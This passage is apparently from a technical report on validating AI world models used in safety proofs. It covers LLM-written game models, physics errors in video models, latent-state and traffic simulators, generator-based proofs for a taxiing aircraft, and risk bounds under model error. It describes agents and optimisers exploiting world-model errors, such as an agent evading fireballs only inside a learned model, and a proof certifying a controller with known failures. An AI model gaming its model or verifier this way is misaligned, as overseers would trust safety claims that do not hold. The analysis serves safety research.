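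This works for quantities the system controls. A pump can limit its flow and an insulin controller can limit its dose, but no controller can control how much foam falls off a tank, when a patient bleeds or what someone eats for lunch. For quantities like these, the developer has to find a limit that holds in practice or monitor the quantity and respond in time. For an AI system that talks to people, the uncontrolled quantities include who reads its answers and what they do next, so the validation data would have to come from people like the eventual users.

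## Whether learned and AI-written world models can be validated

The insulin simulator and the nozzle models consist of equations that people chose, so a reviewer who doubts a prediction can ask which equation might fail. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect AI systems to write many world models or learn them from data. A network that has learned to predict the next frame of a video contains no such equations, and a program written by an AI system may be too long for anyone to check fully. Developers therefore have to support these models mainly with tests. The FDA's guidance on device simulations excludes stand-alone machine learning, so it offers little help with learned models.

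### World models written by language models

Dalrymple and colleagues give a world model written by a language model a level that depends on how well people audit it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model these auditors would receive. They asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to turn short descriptions of games and everyday decisions into formal world models, and collected 410 of them. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of what happens next and what each player observes.

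Software first audited each world model by running it and checking that it was consistent, for example that the probabilities of the possible next states added up to one and that every action led to a state the model defined. Of the 135 world models of nine simple games, 134 passed. This audit resembles what engineers call verification, and a world model of the wrong game can pass it.

The researchers then compared each game model with a reference model that they had written themselves. Software matched up the players, states and actions, so that a different name did not count as an error, and followed both models for three moves from the start. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the new model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the new model's structure that the reference supports. The final score, called structural F1, combines them:

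F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

For example, the three rules for the water tank with low, middle and high levels allow five steps. A language model that listed all five steps and fifteen invalid ones would have a coverage of 100% and a precision of 25%, so its F1 would be 0.40. The 134 game models that passed the audit had a slightly lower mean F1 of 0.366, and only 28 of them matched the reference exactly. Claude Opus 5 passed the audit every time but had the lowest mean F1, 0.171. In one bidding game, it invented bids that the description ruled out, and its model ended up with 101 states.

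The score penalizes a model for splitting one state into two equivalent ones, although the game is the same. Three of ten world models that people wrote by hand for even simpler problems scored between 0.68 and 0.78. But half of the AI-written game models scored below 0.18, and differences in style seem unlikely to fully explain scores that low. The results also varied when the researchers repeated the same request. They sent each language model the same description of each game three times, and all three answers matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

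Extra structure may not harm a proof. If a language model gives the tank a leak that doesn't exist, the designers have to prove the tank safe with and without the leak, which is harder but still sound. But if it adds a nonexistent drain that the controller can open in an emergency, the designers may prove the tank safe by relying on that drain. Missing structure is dangerous more often. On the games, the language models mostly added structure. On open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models mostly left structure out, and only 104 of 135 world models passed even the mechanical audit.

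Some proposals for safe AI depend on quantities calculated from the world model, such as *reachability* (which states can still occur), *reversibility* (whether an action can be undone) and *empowerment* (how much people can still influence the outcome). A single wrong step in the model can change these quantities completely. Suppose a robot can cut a cable that nobody can repair. If a language model adds a "repair" step to the world model, then according to the model, cutting the cable is reversible, every state that needs the cable is reachable again, and people seem to have lost no influence. A robot that avoids only irreversible actions could then cut the cable.

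Djaffal and colleagues found that the name of a country alone could change the structure. Llama 3.3 represented one workplace dispute with 8 states when the description named India, and with a chain of 16 when it gave a Native American setting in the United States. They collected only one answer for each version, so some of the difference may be chance. They also did not measure whether such changes would alter a planner's decisions. An automatic checklist of required content passed all 135 game models, so a developer who used only the checklist and the mechanical audit would have missed nearly all of these errors.

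A game's rules determine whether a world model of it is correct. A workplace dispute has no comparable standard, because any reference model is only another person's opinion of the situation. Validating a world model of a dispute would mean using it to predict what people will do and then observing whether they do it.

### Gravity in generated video

A video model predicts how a scene will look over the next few seconds, and some developers present such models as simulators of the physical world. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this idea by training models on simulated balls that rolled, collided and fell. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the velocity error was 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and a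 hundred times more training data made no consistent difference. The models seemed to imitate the nearest example they had seen. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model might make a slow ball turn round for no reason.

Large commercial and open models have since seen far more video, but they still do badly when a test specifies the physics. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built household scenes in a physics simulator, such as a book sliding into a can. They gave ten video models the first frame and a description that included the gravity, friction and initial speed. To measure the gravity in a generated video, they tracked the objects and re-ran the simulator with different values until its motion matched the video's. On correct videos from the simulator, this method was off by 3.6%. On the generated videos, the error in gravity ranged from 73.5%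 for the best model to 140.3% for the worst. These figures count a value that could not be measured as a 100% error. When the description specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, the best model's motion fitted a value of 11.8, which is higher than the Earth's gravity.

The researchers also tested pairs of conditions on either side of a threshold. In one pair, a fast book knocks the can onto a shelf and a slower one leaves it on the table. A model that predicts the can will land on the shelf whatever the book's speed is right half the time, so they measured how often a model got both cases right. The best model did so in 42.1% of pairs. MiniMax-H3, the model with the most accurate gravity, was right in 69.6% of single cases near a threshold but in only 18.7% of pairs. Safety specifications are usually about thresholds, such as the rim of a tank, so accuracy on pairs is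 more relevant.

Standard measures of picture quality would not have revealed these failures. On three such measures, a video that only repeated the first frame scored better than all ten models.

Averages can also mislead by hiding errors in individual videos, as *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found in three older open models. A video model starts from random noise set by a number called the *seed*. With one seed, CogVideoX made a thrown disk fall at about 11.4 metres per second squared, whichever value between 5 and 15 the researchers requested. With another seed, the disk fell at about 7.1, again regardless of the request. The average is 9.25, quite close to the Earth's gravity, although neither video was right. An automatic rater of physical plausibility did not detect these errors. The evidence is limited because many of the videos contained no motion that the researchers could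 measure, and most of the remaining cases had too few measurable videos to rule out a small response to the request.

The best evidence in favour of video models comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (2026), in which Li, Wang and colleagues further trained six existing video models on 5,206 simulated videos of ceiling lamps swinging during earthquakes. Nothing in the training stated a physical law. A real pendulum takes longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10, and this effect was barely present in the training videos. Five of the six models reproduced it when given the previous two seconds of motion. Four of the six also gave lamps plausible periods when the rods were shorter or longer than any in training.

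This result seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. The likely explanation is that they trained their models from scratch, whereas the lamp models had already learned from large collections of video. Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch. On ordinary test videos, these had about half the error of the best of the six pretrained models. A regulator who compared only average errors would have wrongly chosen one of them, even though they extrapolated correctly to new rod lengths in fewer than half of the trials.

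Even the good models failed in important ways. Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only one of the six usually made it swing properly once released, and two left it hanging in the air. In another test, a block rocking during an earthquake lost only 31% as much speed as it should have when it hit the floor. A brief impact adds little to the average error, but it may be the only moment in the video when anything breaks.

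Further training helps with specified physics too. It reduced one PhysResponse model's error from 93% to between 13% and 16% for speed, and from 140% to between 40% and 69% for gravity, on kinds of interaction the model had not seen in training. Developers can probably make a video model much more accurate for one narrow purpose if they have a good simulator to supply the training videos, but they could then consider using the simulator instead.

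Most of these tests compare one model with another, which is not yet validation. The lamp researchers also tried a photograph of a real lamp, and the timing of the generated swing matched the pendulum equation, but they had no recording of that lamp swinging. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) comes closer to validation, with 130 real videos and checks based on laws such as the conservation of energy. The video models did poorly on these checks even when their output looked good. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) reports a similar gap between smooth motion and correct measurements for eight models on 40 tasks, including optics, fluids and heat.

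### Latent states and simulated traffic

Many robots and game-playing systems use world models that never produce images. A *latent-state model* compresses a system's observations into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. The tests for video models don't apply directly, because an evaluator can't track an object such as a falling can by looking at those numbers.

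*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains why good predictions are not enough to validate a world model for safety. A latent state may contain everything a system needs for its task and still omit information it needs for safety. The planning system MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards and good moves without reconstructing what it observes. If a warehouse robot with such a model is rewarded for speed, the model may give wet and dry floors the same latent state, because the robot finished just as fast on both in training. The model would be accurate by its own measure until the robot had to stop for someone and needed more distance on a wet floor.

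One could train a second network to detect hazards from the latent state. If it detects the wet floor, the latent state contains that information, but the planner may still not use it. Similarly, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that video models' internal states contain a readable signal of whether a motion is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the laws of physics. A developer would therefore have to vary the hazard in the real world and check whether the latent-state model's predictions change.

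Driving simulators seem easier to validate because traffic recordings are plentiful. In *World Models*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described the faults of an earlier generation of simulators. One learned simulator placed vehicles outside the road, another made drivers break basic traffic rules, and in a video from a third, parked cars disappeared between frames. Developers commonly measured image realism, the distance between predicted and recorded paths, and the number of rule violations and collisions.

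Recorded paths are real validation data, but they cover only what the drivers did at the time. Suppose a recorded car slowed gently and the car behind it did the same. If an automated vehicle brakes hard in the simulator instead, no recording shows how the following driver would have reacted. The simulated reaction may decide whether there is a crash, and the average error over recorded paths is almost no evidence of whether that reaction is realistic. A simulator can also lose a hazard entirely, as the vanishing cars show. A manufacturer would then see fewer collisions and might mistake this for an improvement in the vehicle.

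The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to validate simulation results against physical tests, and this would presumably apply to learned simulators too. The manufacturer would stage the hard braking on a track and compare the gap between the cars with the simulated one, which would give usable evidence for that manoeuvre at those speeds. With a conventional simulator, the manufacturer could then argue from the equations that the cars should behave similarly at nearby speeds. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that a learned simulator deserves less trust outside the tested range, so the manufacturer would probably need more track tests, at more closely spaced speeds.

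### Proofs about generated images

Researchers have already used a learned model as part of a formal safety proof. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a small aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses images of the runway from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the direction it points. A simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle. The equations of motion are well known, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels look like a runway.

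The researchers therefore trained a second network, a *generator*, to produce runway images. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They then connected the generator to the controller to form one network that takes these four numbers and outputs a steering angle, whereas the controller alone takes a 128-pixel image. Existing proof tools can handle four inputs.

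The proof works as follows:

1. Divide all the positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the most extreme steering angles that any generated image could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft might enter next.
4. Work backwards from the cells that lie off the runway, and mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach one.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can't leave the runway. Unmarked cells include every position on the runway, as long as the heading is reasonably straight. Katz and colleagues also calculated where the aircraft could go from any position on the runway if it started within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and found that it would be near the centre line within 16 seconds and stay there. The proof was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards.

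Step 3 is a sound over-approximation, because it includes every cell the aircraft could reach and some that it couldn't, but Step 2 is not, because it covers only the images the generator can make. To measure how much Step 2 left out, the researchers found the most similar image within the generator's range for each of their 10,000 training images. On their scale, changing one pixel from white to black is a distance of 1. The generator's *recall* is the share of training images that have a match within a chosen distance. This measure exposed a faulty generator that drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line.

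This test has three weaknesses as validation. First, it used the same images as the training, so engineers would call it calibration. Second, the images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. Third, the proof doesn't cover a real image that only resembles a generated one, and a neural network can react quite differently to two images that look alike.

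The last weakness has occurred in practice. The controller came from an earlier project in which researchers looked for failures. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes sequences of small disturbances to the images that made the network steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The 2021 proof doesn't contradict this, because the generator produces images without those disturbances. So a controller with known failures could correctly receive a safety proof, and readers would need to ask what the generator leaves out to understand how.

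Later researchers have improved parts of the method. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that the original proof needed, such as shrinking 200-by-360-pixel colour images to 8-by-16 greyscale and replacing the first generator with a smaller network that imitated it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) covers taxiing and a car's emergency braking, and runs the proof procedure on the braking problem. It also addresses the first weakness by measuring the fidelity of its world model on held-out images.

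Held-out images still can't show that a generator covers everything a camera might see. They support a claim about images of the same kind, but the proof needs much stronger evidence: a limit on the worst error over every image the camera might see. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established method for mathematically describing the range of real images a system might meet. The most unusual view of a runway can't be measured the way the water tank's designers could measure the greatest flow through a pipe.

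### How an optimiser finds the errors

Accuracy tests usually use situations chosen in advance or drawn at random. An optimiser, such as a planner or a training algorithm, instead searches for the situations with the best predicted results, which tend to include those where the model overestimates the results.

Suppose an engineer uses a learned model to compare 100 controllers and picks the one with the lowest predicted peak water level in the tank. In reality, every controller lets the water reach 98 litres. The model's errors average zero, but a typical prediction is off by 1.6 litres. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 93 litres. With 10,000 controllers, it will be about 90, and the engineer will report a margin of 10 litres when the real margin is 2. Searching more controllers finds a larger error even though the model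 is just as accurate.

In 2018, the AI researchers David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration that an agent can exploit errors in a learned world model. In their system, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, one network compressed images from the environment and another predicted how the compressed states would change. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside such a model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the model from firing at all, but these didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, so that the agent could no longer rely on the model's errors.

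Current video models have many errors that an optimiser could exploit. One of the three that Khanbayov and Kurban tested usually left a dropped disk hanging near its starting point, even when they asked for violent acceleration under extreme gravity. A household robot that used this model to compare ways of putting down a glass would wrongly conclude that letting go of it in mid-air is safe.

A common remedy is to penalise uncertain predictions. Wang and colleagues list a method called MOPO among the defences of this kind. It trains the system on an adjusted reward:

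adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets how cautious the system should be. Let the reward be the number of litres that a controller manages to store. A familiar controller has a predicted reward of 92 and an uncertainty of 1, and an unusual one has 96 and an uncertainty of 6. Without the penalty the optimiser prefers the unusual controller. If λ is 1, the adjusted rewards are 91 and 90, and it chooses the familiar one.

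The penalty works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several models, or sampling one model several times, and measuring how much the answers differ. In the PhysWeep results, the disk fell at 11.4 with one seed and 7.1 with another, so comparing seeds would have raised a warning. But when the researchers asked the same model for a ball that bounces badly, every measurable video showed one that bounced almost perfectly. Because these wrong answers agreed, the penalty would have been close to zero. Models of the tank would also agree on wrong answers if they all learned from logs made before somebody connected the second pipe.

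Developers can also try the chosen controller on the real system, add the results to the training data and optimise again. The new measurements then cover the situations the latest controller leads to, whereas a fixed test set can't adapt as the controller changes. But developers need a fresh trial to validate the improved model, and the first real trial may itself cause one of the failures that matter most.

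A proof that a controller is safe may succeed only because the world model is wrong. In the taxiing study this risk was small because the controller predated the generator and couldn't have adapted to its faults. The risk would be larger if developers trained the controller with the generator. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines a similar generator with methods for learning the controller. A reviewer of such work would want to see the controller tested on images from another source.

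Wang and colleagues make the same point about evaluation in general. A world model is more useful for evaluating a system if it is independent of that system, and models that share data or internal parts with the controller can fail together with it. A regulator could ask the developer to train the controller in one world model and prove it safe in another, built by different people from different data. The second model might still be wrong, but the controller could not have learned to exploit its particular errors.

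### Where the evidence is already usable

Almost any of these models can help to find failures, because people can check each suspected failure on the real system or in a trusted simulator. If a learned driving simulator predicts a crash that turns out to be impossible, the manufacturer only wastes some time testing it on the track. Used this way, the model has little influence over the final decision, so it requires little validation. A result showing no crashes needs more validation, because it depends on the model being right in every case where it predicted no crash, and no one checks those cases on the track.

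The case for further use is strongest for generators and video models trained for one narrow task. The evidence for the swinging lamp would support predictions about similar lamps if the last two seconds of motion are known and someone has first compared the predictions with real lamps. It would not support predictions about impacts. A taxiing proof could reasonably support a supervised trial on the runway and in the conditions that the generator's images came from, if the developer first measured the generator's fidelity on held-out images from the real camera. No regulator has accepted either use, and these judgments are inferences from how regulators treat other simulations.

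World models written by language models are usable where an authoritative set of rules exists, such as the definition of a game or a communication protocol, because people can check the model against the rules line by line. They would have to check every model, since only about one in five of the game models was exactly right. For a hospital ward or an electricity market, a model written this way is a useful first draft for experts, who would look first for what is missing. They would still need to compare it with observations of the ward or market before calling it valid.

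There is not yet enough evidence for a proof to rely solely on a general-purpose video model, a latent-state model or a learned model of traffic. Video models have at least been tested thoroughly, and their failures are specific enough for developers to work on. The evidence for latent-state models is weaker because an outsider can't easily tell which hazards they represent. A developer could still use a latent-state model to control a machine if the safety argument relied instead on a separate monitor and a backup controller, with a simpler world model that engineers can measure.

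## How small a risk a proof can support when the model may be wrong

Even a carefully validated world model will be slightly wrong somewhere, so a developer has to work out how much a small error weakens a proof. Errors add up over time, so the model usually has to be far more accurate than the claim it supports. The chance of a larger mistake that nobody has noticed also limits how small a risk anyone can claim.

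### How small errors add up

Suppose a verifier proves that the water tank overflows within n control cycles with probability at most p. The proof covers only the model, and the real system may behave slightly differently from the model in each cycle.

A *coupling* compares the model with the world by running both on the same random numbers so that they agree as often as possible. For example, the model may give a 70% chance of low flow in the next cycle when the true chance is 69.9%. Both can use the same random whole number from 1 to 1,000, with low flow in the model if the number is at most 700 and in the world if it is at most 699. Each then has low flow with its own probability, but they differ only when the number is 700, which happens one time in a thousand. Mathematicians call the smallest achievable chance of a difference the *total variation distance*.

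Now assume that this distance is at most ε in every state the system can reach, whatever the system does there. A bound on the real risk follows in four steps:

1. Start both runs in the same state. After one cycle they still agree with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. As long as they agree, the same reasoning applies to the next cycle. They therefore agree throughout all n cycles with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.
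3. If they agree throughout, the real tank overflows only if the model's tank does, and the chance of that is at most p.
4. If they part at any point, assume the worst, which is that the real tank overflows. The chance of parting is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Adding the last two gives

real risk ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)^n

and the extra term is never more than nε.

Suppose the proved risk is one in a million over n = 1,000 cycles, which take the tank just under three hours. If ε is 10^-3, the runs agree throughout with probability at least 0.37, so the bound on the real risk is 63% and the proof is nearly worthless. If ε is 10^-6, they agree with probability at least 0.999 and the bound is about 0.1%, still a thousand times the proved risk. To keep the extra term as small as the proved risk, ε has to be about 10^-9. Over a year the tank runs about 3.2 million cycles, and the bound rises to 96% even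 with ε at 10^-6.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a more general version that allows the model to have fewer and coarser states than the system it describes. They also showed that no smaller bound holds in general. For example, a system that never fails and one that fails with probability ε at each step are within ε of each other at every step, but after n steps their chances of failure differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^n. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) confirms the result.

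In a particular case, the bound can be much larger than the actual error. Bian and Abate simplified a weather model for a holiday resort and calculated a 36.54% chance of two consecutive rainy days in the next three, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.3 percentage points. The exact answer was 36.58%, so the actual error was 0.04 points. They could calculate the guarantee because both models were sets of equations, but when a model is compared with the real world, ε has to come from evidence.

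That evidence has to compare individual states. Some researchers have used a weaker condition that compares only groups of states linked by a chain of near neighbours. A tank at 90 litres behaves almost like one at 91, which behaves almost like one at 92, and so on up to 100. If the whole chain counts as one group, a model may treat a tank at 90 litres like one at 100. Bian and Abate proved that under this condition the chance of reaching a given state within two steps can be 0 in one case and 1 in the other, however small ε is.

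Small errors are also hard to detect. Suppose an ideal observer sees one run of 1,000 cycles and has to guess whether it came from the model or the world. By another of Bian and Abate's theorems, the observer will be right at most 82% of the time if ε is 10^-3, and at most 50.05% of the time if ε is 10^-6, barely better than chance.

### Why an average error is not enough

Developers usually report a model's average error on test data, but the bound needs a limit on the error that holds in every reachable state. Suppose the engineers test the tank model on logs from an old controller, which let the level rise above 85 litres in only one cycle in 10,000. Suppose also that the model is perfect below 85 litres and always wrong above. Its average error is then 10^-4, and using that figure for ε would add only about 10 percentage points to the risk bound over 1,000 cycles. But a new controller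 that keeps the tank nearly full would spend most of its time above 85 litres, where the model is always wrong, so the correct bound would be 100%.

An average error is enough if the engineers take it over the states that the new controller visits, because the chance that the model and the real system diverge during a run is at most the sum of the expected errors at each step. Since those states depend on the controller, the engineers would have to collect data with the new controller running, or show that it visits no state much more often than the old one did. If no state is more than 50 times as common as in the logs, the average error can grow at most 50-fold.

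In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) faced the same difficulty in seeking guarantees for controllers designed with learned models. They dropped earlier methods' assumption that the real system was one of the candidate models, but they still needed a model with low training error and "a good exploration distribution", meaning data from the right range of situations. They guarantee that the controller will perform nearly as well as possible, not that it is safe. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it leads the controller to states where the model is too favourable, as happened with the agent in the fireball game.

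### Doubt about the model as a whole

A measured limit on ε could itself be false. The tank's engineers might be 99% sure that the limit holds everywhere and allow a 1% chance that it fails because of something like a forgotten second pipe.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this kind of doubt in estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

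P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it is. The second term is the product of these, one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's estimate. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier supplies P(X | A), and the other probabilities have to come from elsewhere.

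Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A proof checker nearly eliminates errors in the calculations, which is a considerable gain, since about 11% of the statistical results contained errors in a sample they cite of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. But the theory and the model can still be wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

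In safety reports on particle accelerators, the calculated risk can be much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Physicists put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit it set on the annual risk. The argument was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed. Correcting the flaw lowered the estimate, so a flawed argument does not always mean a higher risk.

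*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 of a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The paper concludes that the upper bound on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

P(X | not A) is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, avoid estimating it by assuming the worst. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is at most y. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement gives the system a failure probability of exactly y if the expert is right, and certain failure if the expert is wrong:

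risk ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With 1% doubt and a proved risk of one in a million, the result is 0.01 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001, or about 1%. Improving the proved risk to one in a billion still gives about 1%. The doubt and the proved risk enter the formula in the same way, so nobody can claim a risk smaller than the doubt.

Bishop and colleagues were responding to reasoning that people seemed to use during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. They seemed to argue that if they were reasonably confident the failure probability was below 10^-4, they could safely treat 10^-3 as true. By the formula, that requires 99.91% confidence that the probability is below 10^-4.

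We can combine the two bounds by setting x to the doubt about whether ε holds in every reachable state. The table gives the highest possible real risk over 1,000 steps when the proved risk is one in a million.

| Error per step (ε) | No doubt | 0.01% doubt | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| 10^-6 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 10^-9 | 0.0002% | 0.010% | 1.0% |

When a model is crude, a developer gains most by reducing its error, ε. Once ε is down to 10^-6, a developer who still has 1% doubt about the model gains almost nothing from more accuracy and should look for things the model omits, such as a forgotten pipe.

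### How much testing can achieve

The obvious way to show that an error is rare is to test many times without seeing it. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below ε takes about 3/ε independent trials without an error, by the same arithmetic as Wilks's 59 runs. For a rate of 10^-9, that is about 3 billion trials, which would take about 950 years at one tank cycle every 10 seconds.

The engineers could also count overflows without using the model. To show that a run of 1,000 cycles overflows at most once in a million runs, they would need 3 million runs without an overflow, which is again 3 billion cycles. Checking the model by repeated trials therefore takes no fewer cycles than testing the system. A proof saves effort only if some of the evidence for its world model comes from something other than repeated trials, or if several controllers can share the same evidence.

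Testing is much better at reducing doubt about whether the system works at all. Bishop and colleagues calculated the highest risk consistent with an expert's belief that the probability of failure is at most 0.0005.

| Trials without failure | 10% doubt | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

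A single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst case is then a system that fails rarely enough to have passed the tests but often enough to matter, and each further success makes this case less serious. The bound never falls below the expert's original 0.0005 unless the expert also thinks the system may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest that a formal proof about a very simple system could justify this belief. If the expert sees a 90% chance of no faults and has 1% doubt, 1,000 trials without a failure lower the bound to 0.00003.

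By the same method, 1,000 trials without a failure would reduce the earlier figure of 1%, for a proved risk of one in a million, to about five in a million. This figure is only for the next use, and Bishop and colleagues warn against applying it to a long series of uses. A fault that causes one failure in 100,000 uses has a 99% chance of going undetected in 1,000 tests but is almost certain to cause a failure during a million uses. Over the life of a system, the doubt stays close to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the tests represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure.

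Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again. Such an observer would have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving even odds of a billion more. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can give even odds of a million hours only if they were nearly convinced of the million hours before testing. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

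A good record with similar products reduces doubt only slowly. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the observer had no opinion of it before, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a team's first ten world models were all adequate, there would still be about an 8% chance that the eleventh is not. After 1,000 successes, the chance of failure would be about 0.1%.

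Computers have since made it much easier to run simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps, but point out that testing is then limited by how far one can trust the test equipment and its ability to identify failures correctly. They also say that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and that their earlier paper is commonly misread as setting a universal limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5.

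### The targets for aircraft and reactors

In an ARIA (2024) announcement, Dalrymple, a proponent of guaranteed safe AI, hoped to make AI systems as reliably safe as people expect nuclear power stations and airliners to be. Dalrymple and colleagues want the most dangerous AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They don't propose a numerical failure rate, and neither does Ammann in the newer plan.

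The best-known target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a critical system that just met this target would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so the target is not unreasonable. But under the conservative bound, a developer who relied on a world model to show such a rate would need the chance that the model was seriously wrong to be less than one in a billion.

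Aviation authorities do not ask anyone to demonstrate that rate for software. The figure quoted in 1993 excluded software faults, and developers followed DO-178 instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then accepting an insufficient method instead. They mention that some people called their summary a caricature. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

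The Sizewell B reactor had a more modest target. Its software-based main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure on the evidence of careful development and extensive analysis of the program. Representative tests supported it only after the reactor was licensed.

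A regulator of AI could do the same by setting a weaker requirement for the proof and a stricter one for an independent backup. Targets can also become stricter overall, though. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the whole protection system at Sizewell B was allowed to fail at most once in ten million demands, while the requirement for a newer British reactor design was at most once in a billion.

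### What softens the limits

A strict reading of the coupling argument counts any difference between the model and the world as a failure, even if the model predicts a flow of 0.94 litres per second and the pipe delivers 0.93. A sound over-approximation avoids this problem. If the model allows any flow up to 2 litres per second, ε is only the chance that the real flow exceeds 2 in a given cycle, so ε can be tiny even if the model predicts the flow badly. The four steps work as before, with "the world does something the model allows" in place of "the runs agree", and with p as the worst risk under any behaviour the model allows.

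Physical laws can support a limit like this without billions of trials. The width of the pipe and the power of the pump restrict the flow at every hour and water level, so a few measurements cover situations that nobody has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of engineering reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

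Littlewood and Strigini explain why this works less well for software. Engineers can build a physical structure to withstand more stress than it will meet, and if it survives that stress, they have good reason to trust it under less. But a program fails on particular combinations of inputs, so passing a difficult test does not guarantee that it will pass an easier one. Learned world models probably resemble programs in this respect, so physical law is most useful for models made of equations.

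The conservative bound also assumes that the system always fails if the model is wrong, which is often too pessimistic. If the pipe delivers less than the model allows, the tank is safer than the proof requires. If the engineers could show that only one in 50 of the possible mistakes in the model would lead to an overflow, a 1% chance that the model is wrong would add only 0.02 percentage points to the risk. But they would need evidence for that figure, and Ord and colleagues think few people would dispute that we have very little idea of the corresponding number for the Large Hadron Collider. An optimised controller would also tend to make the harmful mistakes more likely to matter. Choosing cautious values for everything in the model isn't enough either, because a generous limit on the first pipe doesn't account for water from a second.

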